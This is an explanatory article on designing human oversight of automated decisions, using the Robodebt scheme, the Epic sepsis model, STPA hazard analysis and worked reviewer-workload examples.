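# Closed-loop human oversight of automated decisions: feedback, operating conditions and simulation before release

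## What a closed loop is, and why a human check alone is not enough

Closed-loop human oversight means running automated decisions so that people can see what the software does, change a decision in time, and learn from how earlier decisions turned out. Public agencies, lenders, hospitals and employers use software to make decisions about people or to advise the staff who make them, and they often keep a person in the process as a safeguard. Whether that person prevents any harm depends largely on what they see, what they can do about it, and whether anyone fixes the system once its mistakes are found.

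### Decisions, recommendations and oversight

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines a decision about a person or process. A decision-support system recommends, scores or flags, while a person formally decides. Either can use a fixed rule instead of artificial intelligence. The reviewer is the person who checks the system's outputs and intervenes. In an override, the reviewer replaces the system's output with a different decision.

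*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS considers oversight effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm, so a signature on each decision is not enough.

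A decision-support system can become an automated one, with no change to its code, when staff accept its recommendations because a computer produced them. This tendency is known as automation bias. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the score, according to observers' reports rather than a count of cases. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume by default that the system is automated, and to oversee it accordingly.

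EU law addresses part of this problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to the National Law Review's summary, it prohibits such decisions unless the person consents or another condition applies, such as necessity for a contract. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the article, as it then stood, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21. Thomas Helbing's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that the dispute began when a consumer failed to get credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that whoever used the score made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract.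 According to Michalsons, it then returned the case to the court in Wiesbaden to settle whether a German exemption permitted such scoring. The ruling concerns a score that one company passes to another. Its reasoning plausibly extends to an agency whose staff nearly always follow their own software, but that was not the case before the Court, and the Court set no percentage for "strongly".

### The control loop

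In engineering, a controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a device, acts on a process and receives information about the effects as feedback. It uses the feedback to update its picture of the process, and that picture guides its next action. The loop is closed when somebody observes the results of decisions and uses them to correct later ones. A benefit agency that sends debt notices and never finds out which were wrong runs an open loop, no matter how many officials sign the notices. Even when feedback arrives, it may change nothing because the people in charge keep their old picture of the process.

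*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of human oversight on this loop. Overseers monitor the system, assess what they see against the goals of oversight, decide whether to act, and then intervene or leave things alone. An intervention changes the work, which produces new information to monitor. For example, a radiologist whose hospital uses software to detect bleeding in brain scans might notice a false alarm, judge it a risk to the patient, decide to override it and change the report.

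Each step can fail. The relevant signs may never reach the overseer, or the overseer may miss or misread them. An overseer who reads them correctly may still lack the permission, skill or will to act, or may have no workable action at that moment. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor designs give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. They judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having a person present does not by itself count as success.

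They also argue that one loop is seldom enough, and distinguish at least three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** corrects one case. The radiologist rewrites one patient's report before anyone treats the patient on the strength of it.
- **Systemic oversight** corrects the system. A developer follows the model's performance over many scans, sees it decline and retrains the model. The remedy may equally lie in the task, the staff or the organisation.
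- **Compliance oversight** enforces rules and contracts. A hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining.

The layers tend to run at different speeds. An override takes effect at once, while a retraining decision may rest on days or weeks of accumulated data. Compliance is harder to place. Gaube and colleagues describe its monitoring as real-time, but an order to retrain a model takes longer to carry out than a correction to a report. One person can also work in two layers. A radiologist who overrides a false alarm corrects that case, and reporting the pattern to the developers starts the process of fixing the same error in other cases.

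The evidence for this framework is still limited. The researchers filled in a template based on it for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found a risk that responsibility would get lost between two overseers. This supports using the framework to find gaps in a design, but does not show how much harm it would prevent in use.

### Robodebt: corrected cases, uncorrected system

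From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated it and made 57 recommendations. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), from the law blog barnoldlaw, reprints the overview of the inquiry's final report, which explains how the scheme worked.

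The Department of Human Services (DHS) compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that recipients had declared. In earlier years a mismatch only prompted a manual review, and compliance officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Robodebt instead required recipients to explain the difference online. If a recipient did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period and raised a debt wherever the average exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

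Australian law, however, tied entitlement to what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a recipient earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then has no work and claims benefit for the other 13. Averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight of the year. The recipient truthfully declared no income while out of work, but now appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of those fortnights. The ANU Reporter reported that, according to departmental data the Commission obtained, almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings over the period.

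Officials knew of the flaw before launch. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says that in November 2014 a policy official at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, called the proposal "flawed" because the law assessed employment income by the fortnight. The department's lawyers raised a similar concern. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging.

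In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of the people contacted got in touch. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the Commission's conclusion from this that, at full scale, 60 per cent of the planned interventions would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. DHS launched the full online scheme in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot or testing the recipients' screens on users. The scheme grew from a limited release to around 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, according to the overview on barnoldlaw, 99,404 recipients, or 76 per cent of the people subject to the online system, had debts based on averaging. The pilot may have understated the problem, though the two percentages do not count quite the same thing.

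After launch, feedback came from several sources, including the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. Its members repeatedly set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove that a person owed anything. In each of those cases, DHS obtained other evidence and recalculated as the tribunal directed, but it went on averaging everyone else's income. It also did not appeal the rulings. The Canberra Times pointed out that first-tier decisions were unpublished, and that an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the rulings public.

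In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the real-time layer worked for people who had the knowledge and confidence to seek review. The same information reached the systemic layer but was not used there.

An outside compliance check can make matters worse if it depends on the inspected body for its facts, because a false clearance gives everyone a reason to stop looking. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, examined Robodebt in early 2017 and reported that April that its rules captured the legal requirements. Ministers and officials then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful, but he had reached his view on false information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his investigation, and that another had intentionally misled DSS officers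 while the Cabinet submission was being prepared in 2015. The Anti-Corruption Commission classed both as serious corrupt conduct, on the balance of probabilities, and cleared the four other people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, had advised that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion, according to the overview on barnoldlaw. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a Royal Commission, estimated that A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts was raised against about 433,000 people, and said that almost A$752 million was pursued from about 381,000 of them. By that count, the refunds are part of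 the larger sum, so adding the A$746 million to the A$1.751 billion would probably count them twice.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* quotes a passage in which the Royal Commission thought that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm". Removing it surely contributed, since the earlier compliance officers had asked employers for details before raising a debt. But a human check does not make a debt lawful if the person applies an unlawful rule. In 2015 DHS also ran a manual version, with staff in place of the online system, and it too raised debts from the employer's figure when a recipient did not respond. Staff were also not free to depart from the results later on. A whistleblower, in the extracts on Self Employed Australia, reported that officers could not check the automated results against evidence a recipient had already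 supplied.

Several recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would help repair the loop. The Commission said the agency should have processes for reviewing and answering feedback from frontline staff. It also said the agency should identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. Finally, it asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

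### A hypothetical benefit-overpayment system

A hypothetical benefit agency handles 10,000 claims a month, 300 of which contain an overpayment. A model flags 600 claims, and 240 of those contain an overpayment. A reviewer decides whether to reclaim money in each flagged case.

| Hypothetical month | Overpayment | No overpayment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the claim | 240 | 360 | 600 |
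| Model does not flag it | 60 | 9,340 | 9,400 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, which here is 240 ÷ 600, or 40 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of real overpayments that the model finds, which is 240 ÷ 300, or 80 per cent. Raising one usually lowers the other, because a model that flags more claims tends to catch more overpayments and raise more false alarms.

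Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The hypothetical model classifies 9,580 of 10,000 claims correctly, or 95.8 per cent. Because overpayments are rare, software that never flagged anything would be 97 per cent accurate but find no overpayments.

If the hypothetical reviewers accept every flag, the agency demands money from 360 people a month who owe none, or 4,320 a year at a steady rate. A faultless reviewer would reject all 360 of those flags but would not catch the 60 overpayments that the model missed, because reviewers see only flagged claims. The false alarms would also continue. If most of them came from people with irregular earnings, the reviewer would see a similar batch every month until somebody changed the model.

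A real agency would not have all the figures in the table. Reviewers can establish the 240 and the 360 by investigating all 600 flagged claims. They can find the 60 that the model missed only by also examining claims it did not flag, and without that figure they cannot calculate the sensitivity.

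## Define the decision, its operating conditions and its hazards

A reviewer can tell that a system has gone wrong only if somebody has written down what it should do and under what conditions. That specification should come before the choice of model and cover the whole decision, including what happens to the person affected. It does not guarantee a sound design. Some Robodebt officials knew that the law assessed income by the fortnight, but the scheme averaged it anyway. An entry for the data in a written specification would at least have shown the mismatch to everyone who had to approve the design.

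### The specification

A first draft for the hypothetical benefit agency might look like this:

| Question | Draft entry for the hypothetical agency |
|---|---|
| Who decides what? | The model flags a claim. A reviewer decides whether to reclaim money, and how much. A manager can switch off the flagging. |
| For whom? | Claimants who earn wages from an employer. Self-employed claimants fall outside the scope. |
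| With which data? | Pay for each fortnight, from employers or payslips. |
| How fast? | The case software sends a debt notice 14 days after a flag unless a reviewer dismisses the flag first. |
| At what workload? | 600 flags a month, 45 minutes for each review, 360 hours of reviewers' time a month. |
| What happens to the person? | The agency deducts the debt from later payments. The person can send payslips or appeal. |

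Each entry has to be specific enough that someone could find a case that violates it. For example, "pay for each fortnight" rules out an annual total, which "income data" would allow.

Several fields have their own terms for parts of such a document. In the EU AI Act, "intended purpose" means the use that the provider intends and describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the conditions of use. In ergonomics, the standard ISO 9241-11 uses "context of use" for the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings. In automated driving, "operational design domain" means the conditions in which a driving system should function, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day.

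For the hypothetical agency, the intended purpose might be "to help reviewers find overpayments to employed claimants". The context of use would include the reviewers' limit of 45 minutes per case and their monthly target. The operational design domain would require a pay record for every fortnight and no income from self-employment. Of the three, software can test only whether a case falls within the operational design domain. The term "operating conditions" covers both the human setting and the testable limits.

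### How much conditions matter: the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The model produced a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 per cent. The model's discrimination, measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), was 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient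 without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, giving it a sensitivity of 33 per cent. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

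This was a retrospective study of a single health system, and its results disagreed with Epic's own partly because Epic defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined the onset of sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A later comparison of hospitals, summarised in the university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, also found that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

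Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it in live use at four health systems, and it beat the original at all four. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a silent trial, in which the software scored live patients but clinicians did not see the scores. That paper also cites a 2025 evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi in one hospital's emergency department, where the new version had an AUROC of 0.90 and the old one 0.77. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, also tested the new version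 silently, but without local retraining.

| Version 2 study | Hospital visits | Retrained locally | AUROC per visit | Precision, at stated sensitivity | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13 to 26%, at 60% | 1.9 to 10.3 hours |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 11.4%, at 82.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 14.5%, at 62% | 2 hours |

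The improvement is real, but measured performance still depends on the operating conditions. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, one site needed an alert threshold of 14 to reach 60 per cent sensitivity and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get very different results. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 on the same patients, depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis they used. For predictions over the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is already very ill.

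Results also depend on the unit of measurement. Most studies measure whether the model flagged a patient at some point before sepsis, but clinicians receive individual alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues scored each hourly prediction on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Dutta and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour horizon. Local retraining may explain some of the gap between 0.62 and 0.84, and differences in method the rest, but no study has separated them.

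Researchers also disagree on how to reduce the alerts. Wong and colleagues recommended silencing repeat alerts, which substantially cut the number of alerts in a simulation. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that muting after early false alarms suppressed later alerts that mattered.

It is also unclear how often the model warns clinicians of sepsis they have not already noticed. The first version counted antibiotic orders among its inputs, so a score could rise because a doctor had already acted. Dutta and colleagues concluded that version 2 still performed well before clinicians recognised sepsis. In their study, however, its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before doctors first ordered lactate, a blood test used when they suspect sepsis, although precision improved.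 None of the three 2026 studies tested whether the alerts saved lives. Epic reported that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 and more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

### Checking at run time that a case is in scope

The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will stay within its intended conditions or hand unusual cases to a person. Software can calculate high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody has built a way for it to defer to a person. The check for unusual or out-of-scope cases therefore needs its own rules and should run before a recommendation reaches the reviewer.

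Missing inputs are the easiest to catch. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2 scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available, because early scores proved too variable without one. However, at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, between 9.8 and 30.1 per cent of sepsis cases met the criteria within that first hour and so had no usable score beforehand. Filling in a missing value without telling users is riskier. The software set-up that Dutta and colleagues tested treated a blank oxygen entry as meaning that the patient was breathing room air. That assumption may usually be right, but users cannot tell from the score alone that the software made it.

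Unfamiliar cases take more work, because each value can look normal while the combination does not. Suppose the hypothetical agency's software compares hours worked with pay, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 in the data on which the agency tested the model. One claimant is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both. Another is 1.5 above average on hours and 1.5 below on pay. A simple range check passes both. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure that allows for correlation, separates them. For two standardised values *a* and *b* with correlation *r*, its square is

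(*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) ÷ (1 − *r*²).

The first claimant's distance is about 1.5 and the second's is about 6.7. The second hypothetical claimant may be badly paid, or an official may have mistyped a figure. Either way, the test data provide little information about such a person. The agency still has to choose a cut-off, and a strict one will send many ordinary claims to manual review.

A change in the population of claims may not be visible in any single claim. The hypothetical model in the first section had a precision of 40 per cent when 3 per cent of claims contained an overpayment. If that share fell to 1 per cent and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 80 real overpayments and about 367 correct claims, so its precision would fall to 18 per cent. The software should therefore compare each month's claims with the test data by region, type of work and pattern of earnings.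 Monitoring for drift continues this comparison after release.

When a case fails a check, the software should withhold the recommendation, give the reason and pass the case to a person who has the time and information to decide it. For example, the EDPS says a welfare system that finds a conflict between income records and a claimant's declaration should alert an official and, where necessary, transfer control. What the system does by default matters as much as the alert. When recipients didn't respond, Robodebt calculated debts from averaged income. The hypothetical system should instead request payslips when a claim has a missing fortnight, and should not raise a debt until somebody has examined them.

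The EDPS also recommends showing reviewers a confidence score. This helps with borderline cases but cannot replace the scope check. A score may not be a probability. Dutta and colleagues point out that a sepsis score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent risk. Confidence can be highest where the model had the least training data. Suppose the hypothetical model calculates the probability of an overpayment as 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z is −3 plus 0.5 for every $100 of mismatch between declared and reported income. A mismatch of $1,000 gives 88 per cent. If someone types an extra zero and the mismatch becomes $10,000, the error raises the result above 99.99 per cent.

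### Finding hazards with STPA

Scope checks deal with cases that do not belong in the system. Harm can also arise in cases that do belong, even when every component works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems before release. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could come about. STPA grew out of aerospace and other safety engineering, but MIT lists a report that applies it to health information technology at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

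A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the hypothetical agency:

- **L-1:** A claimant pays money they do not owe, or goes without money they need.
- **L-2:** The public loses money that a claimant does owe.

In STPA, a hazard is narrower than a potential source of harm in general. It is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions, and one that the designers can control. "The reviewer is tired" describes a possible cause, so it comes later in the analysis. The hypothetical hazards are:

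- **H-1:** The agency demands repayment without evidence of pay for the fortnights concerned [L-1].
- **H-2:** The agency goes on collecting after evidence has disproved the debt [L-1].
- **H-3:** The agency lets a real overpayment grow [L-1, L-2].

Turning each hazard round gives a constraint. From H-1 it follows that the agency must hold evidence for each fortnight before it demands repayment.

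The control structure is a diagram of who can direct whom and what feedback they receive. In the hypothetical agency, managers set rules and targets for reviewers, reviewers instruct the case software, and the software changes what a claimant receives. Information should flow back up through payslips, claimants' replies and appeal rulings. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram can immediately reveal a flaw, such as a controller who lacks the feedback needed to choose safely. In this agency, appeal rulings go to the lawyers and never reach the reviewers or their managers.

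A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and the analyst must state the context that makes it so:

| Type | Hypothetical unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Someone does not take the action | The reviewer does not issue a notice when payslips prove an overpayment [H-3]. |
| Someone takes the action | The reviewer issues a notice when the only evidence is an average [H-1]. |
| The timing or order is wrong | The reviewer issues a notice before the claimant's payslips arrive [H-1]. |
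| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The reviewer leaves deductions running after an appeal has cancelled the debt [H-2]. |

The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, so it fits weekly deductions but not a single notice. Leveson and Thomas also forbid removing an item from the list because a safeguard exists. A dangerous recommendation stays on the list even if a reviewer is expected to catch it, because the reviewer may miss it.

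The next step is to identify causal scenarios, many of which involve a controller with an incorrect model of the process. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold. The vibration triggers a touchdown signal, so the computer registers the craft as landed and shuts off the thruster in mid-air.

People also act on false beliefs. In the hypothetical agency, suppose the software fills in a missing fortnight of income with an average, then shows the same red flag it uses for a verified mismatch. The reviewer believes that every flag is based on actual pay. Appeal rulings never reach the reviewer, so months without bad news strengthen that belief. The reviewer then follows every instruction and still issues a notice based on averaged income. Training reviewers to be more vigilant would do little to prevent this, because nothing on the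 screen looks wrong.

In a second kind of scenario, a correct decision does not take effect. For example, the hypothetical reviewer cancels a debt after an appeal, but the agency has already sent the file to a collection firm, and the deductions continue.

Each scenario leads to testable requirements. The hypothetical case software must show the source of every fortnight's figure and block any notice that relies on an average. The agency must send appeal rulings to the reviewer who made the decision and to the manager responsible for the model. A cancellation must reach the collection firm, and the reviewer must receive confirmation that deductions have stopped.

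STPA does not estimate how often any of this will happen, so an agency still needs trials and outcome data to set priorities. Its coverage also depends on the analysts, who can miss contexts or causes even though Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe action as provably complete. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because new practitioners can get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

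### Is there time for a person to act?

A reviewer can be a safeguard only if the time between warning and harm is longer than the time it takes the reviewer to notice the warning, understand it and act, and for the action to take effect. The response time includes any wait in a queue. The comparison should use short warning times and slow responses, because oversight can fail in those cases even when the average warning time is longer than the average response time.

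Wong and colleagues judged in 2026 that the median warning times for sepsis were long enough to reassess a patient or begin treatment. At Emory Healthcare, one of their sites, the median was 1.9 hours, but a quarter of the correctly flagged patients met the criteria for sepsis within 0.7 hours (42 minutes). Suppose staff need 10 minutes to notice an alert, 20 to examine the patient and 40 to order and give antibiotics. The total of 70 minutes is shorter than the median warning time, but more than a quarter of those patients would meet the criteria before receiving antibiotics. Comparing these times shows how much protection to expect from the alert, which is still worth acting on because late treatment can help.

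Office work can fail the same test more slowly. The draft specification for the hypothetical agency allows 360 hours a month for 45-minute reviews, enough for 480 reviews, but the model raises 600 flags. Over a 30-day month, 20 cases arrive each day and reviewers finish 16, so the backlog grows by four a day. By day 56 it reaches 224 cases, or 14 days' work. The case software sends a notice after 14 days unless a reviewer dismisses the flag, so claims flagged after day 56 produce debts before anyone opens the file.

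The agency could add 90 hours of review a month, or raise the model's threshold until it flags no more than 480 claims. It should also change the default so that no notice goes out until a reviewer has approved it. A backlog would then no longer create false debts, though it would delay the recovery of real ones.

Some processes cannot wait for a person to respond. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. Human-factors research cited by the EDPS indicates that people perform worse when they must take over at the last moment. If a person cannot respond in time, the designers need an earlier warning, a slower process, or an automatic safeguard, such as a brake or a block on payment. Leveson and Thomas also describe structures in which any of several operators can abort an operation without going through a chain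 of command. This saves minutes, but it does not help when harm follows in a second or two. If no arrangement leaves enough time and no automatic safeguard works, the organisation should not automate that decision under those conditions.

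## Give reviewers the authority, time and means to intervene

Where a reviewer has time to act, somebody still has to decide when the reviewer should intervene. A reviewer can approve each decision before it takes effect, respond to alerts, watch the system throughout, or check decisions afterwards.

| Arrangement | What it can prevent | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each case | Harm in any case the reviewer sees | Review time for every case | Reviewers have too many cases, or approve from habit |
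| Intervening on alerts | Harm in the cases that trigger an alert | Less review time, plus the work of setting the alert | The alert misses a case, or false alarms teach staff to disregard it |
| Monitoring continuously | Harm that develops while the system runs | A person's full attention | Nothing happens for hours and attention drifts |
| Reviewing afterwards | A repeat of the error, and harm the organisation can still undo | Little, if staff check a sample | The harm is permanent, or the sample misses the people affected |

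Most real processes mix these. In the hypothetical benefit agency, the model acts as an alert across all 10,000 monthly claims, and a reviewer then approves or dismisses each of the 600 it flags. The agency therefore has close control over wrongful debts but almost none over overpayments the model misses.

People are bad at continuous monitoring. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, US investigators found that she was too distracted to act in time, but also that Uber's design had not done enough to keep her watching. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight is ineffective when the job is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander.

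Alerts save reviewers' attention, but they depend on the rule that triggers them. In conformal prediction, software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set holds one answer, the software decides, and if it holds several, a person chooses among them. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people and software together made more accurate decisions on certain tasks when people could choose only from that set. But the guarantee is an average over many cases, so some sets with one answer will be wrong, and no person will see them.

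Checking a sample afterwards is better at finding faults than at protecting individuals. Suppose 12 of the 600 flags in a hypothetical month share the same fault, and the agency checks a random 60 after sending the notices. The sample has about a 72 per cent chance of including at least one of the 12, but on average it includes only 1.2 of them, so most of the people affected receive a wrong notice that goes unchecked. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Part of the sample should still be random, because a system can assign high confidence to a result based on a mistyped figure.

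### Ignoring, overriding, reversing and stopping

Reviewers can intervene in several ways, and software that supports one may not support the others. For example, if a system flags a benefit recipient as "overpaid by $1,000", a reviewer could ignore the flag and decide from the payslips, or override it by changing the finding to "no overpayment". Reversing a debt that the agency has already sent out takes more work, because the reviewer must cancel it, refund the deductions and recall the file from the collection firm. A manager could also move the whole system to a safe state by stopping the flagging and freezing every pending notice while benefits continue.

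Ignoring an output is harmless only if nothing happens by default. Under the 14-day rule in the agency's draft specification, a reviewer who ignores a flag has in effect approved the notice. Similarly, if the timer keeps running after the model is switched off, notices from earlier flags still go out. The designers therefore have to define the safe state for the whole process.

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, has matching clauses.

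### Four conditions, and how to check them

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person needs four things to avert a risk reliably: causal power (some available action would avert it), epistemic access (they know about both the risk and the action), self-control (they are able to carry the action out) and fitting intentions (they want to carry it out). The paper defines an overseer as effective if and only if all four conditions hold. A reviewer who lacks authority or information is therefore ineffective, however well they meet the other conditions.

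**Causal power** is the reviewer's ability to make a relevant difference to the outcome. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that disregards what the reviewer does. A job description is weak evidence that a reviewer has causal power. An assessor should have a reviewer cancel a debt in a test account, then follow the cancellation through the case software, the payment system and the collection firm until the deduction stops.

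**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to act well. To test this, an assessor could pick some closed cases and ask a reviewer, using only the normal screens and files, to show where each income figure came from and what evidence would disprove the debt. Asking about sources matters because Article 14(4) mentions interpreting a system's output but, as Sterz and colleagues point out, not its input, and in Robodebt the averaged income was an input.

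**Self-control** means that the reviewer can choose any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion, boredom and long runs without visible mistakes undermine it, and such runs can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. An assessor can check the agency's logs for signs of fatigue. If reviews take 15 minutes in the morning but four by late afternoon, and overrides disappear over the same hours, fatigue is a likely cause, though the assessor should first check whether easier cases arrive later in the day.

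**Fitting intentions** are hard to observe, but an assessor can read the targets and appraisal forms that shape them. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both hire the strongest candidates and correct unfair recommendations. These duties conflict if correcting unfairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper. Similarly, a reviewer who must write a report after every override, but not after an approval, may approve an output they doubt. The assessor should compare how much effort each choice takes and how it affects the reviewer's standing with their manager. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying, motivating work makes good intentions more likely, though designers may not be able to stop someone who means harm.

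According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. It follows that a reviewer whose manager forbids overrides is not morally responsible for the wrong decisions an override would have stopped. Legal responsibility may differ, and Sterz and colleagues warn against equating the two.

The conditions deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because overseeing a factory robot requires different things from overseeing an admissions tool. They also come from conceptual work, not an experiment. A reviewer who passes every check above is in a position to catch errors, but measuring how many they catch requires a test.

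### How many hours the work takes

An organisation can calculate reviewers' time before it hires anyone. The hypothetical agency's draft allowed 45 minutes for a full review. Suppose the agency now gives every flag a 15-minute check and keeps the full 45 minutes for claims where the records conflict. The short checks alone take

600 × 15 minutes = 9,000 minutes = 150 hours a month.

One reviewer has perhaps 120 usable hours a month after leave, training and meetings. That is enough for 480 checks, which leaves 120 cases unreviewed each month and a backlog of 720 after six months. With the model's precision at 40 per cent, about 72 of the 120 claims left unreviewed each month belong to people who owe nothing.

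A manager could close the gap in hours by cutting each check to 12 minutes, because 600 checks would then take exactly 120 hours. That leaves no slack, so a reviewer who took a week's sick leave would fall about 30 hours, or 150 cases, behind and never catch up. The reviewer still has to open the file and read the claim, so shorter checks would probably leave less time for the work that finds errors, such as ringing an employer about a missing payslip. This damage is harder to see than a backlog, because a hurried approval is counted as finished work.

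A second reviewer raises the total to 240 hours. The short checks use 150 of them, and the other 90 are enough to extend 180 checks to the full 45 minutes. If one reviewer is away for a week, the remaining 210 hours still cover every check. If the agency can't afford another salary, raising the model's threshold is safer for claimants than rushing the checks.

Two reviewers can also examine the same case, which is known as the four-eyes principle. The second may check the first one's decision, or both may decide independently, which the EDPS says reduces the bias from a first judgement. If each hypothetical reviewer misses one wrong flag in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same flag one time in 25. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because two people looking at the same misleading screen will often make the same mistake. Double checks on all 600 flags would take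 300 hours, more than the two reviewers have, so the agency might keep them for the largest debts.

### What organisations do to reviewers

Reviewers with formal authority to override a decision may be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support a job seeker received. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS, they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and the way the system presented its results made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Better training would have helped advisers assess the results, but it would not have allowed them to override a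 category where their manager had prohibited it.

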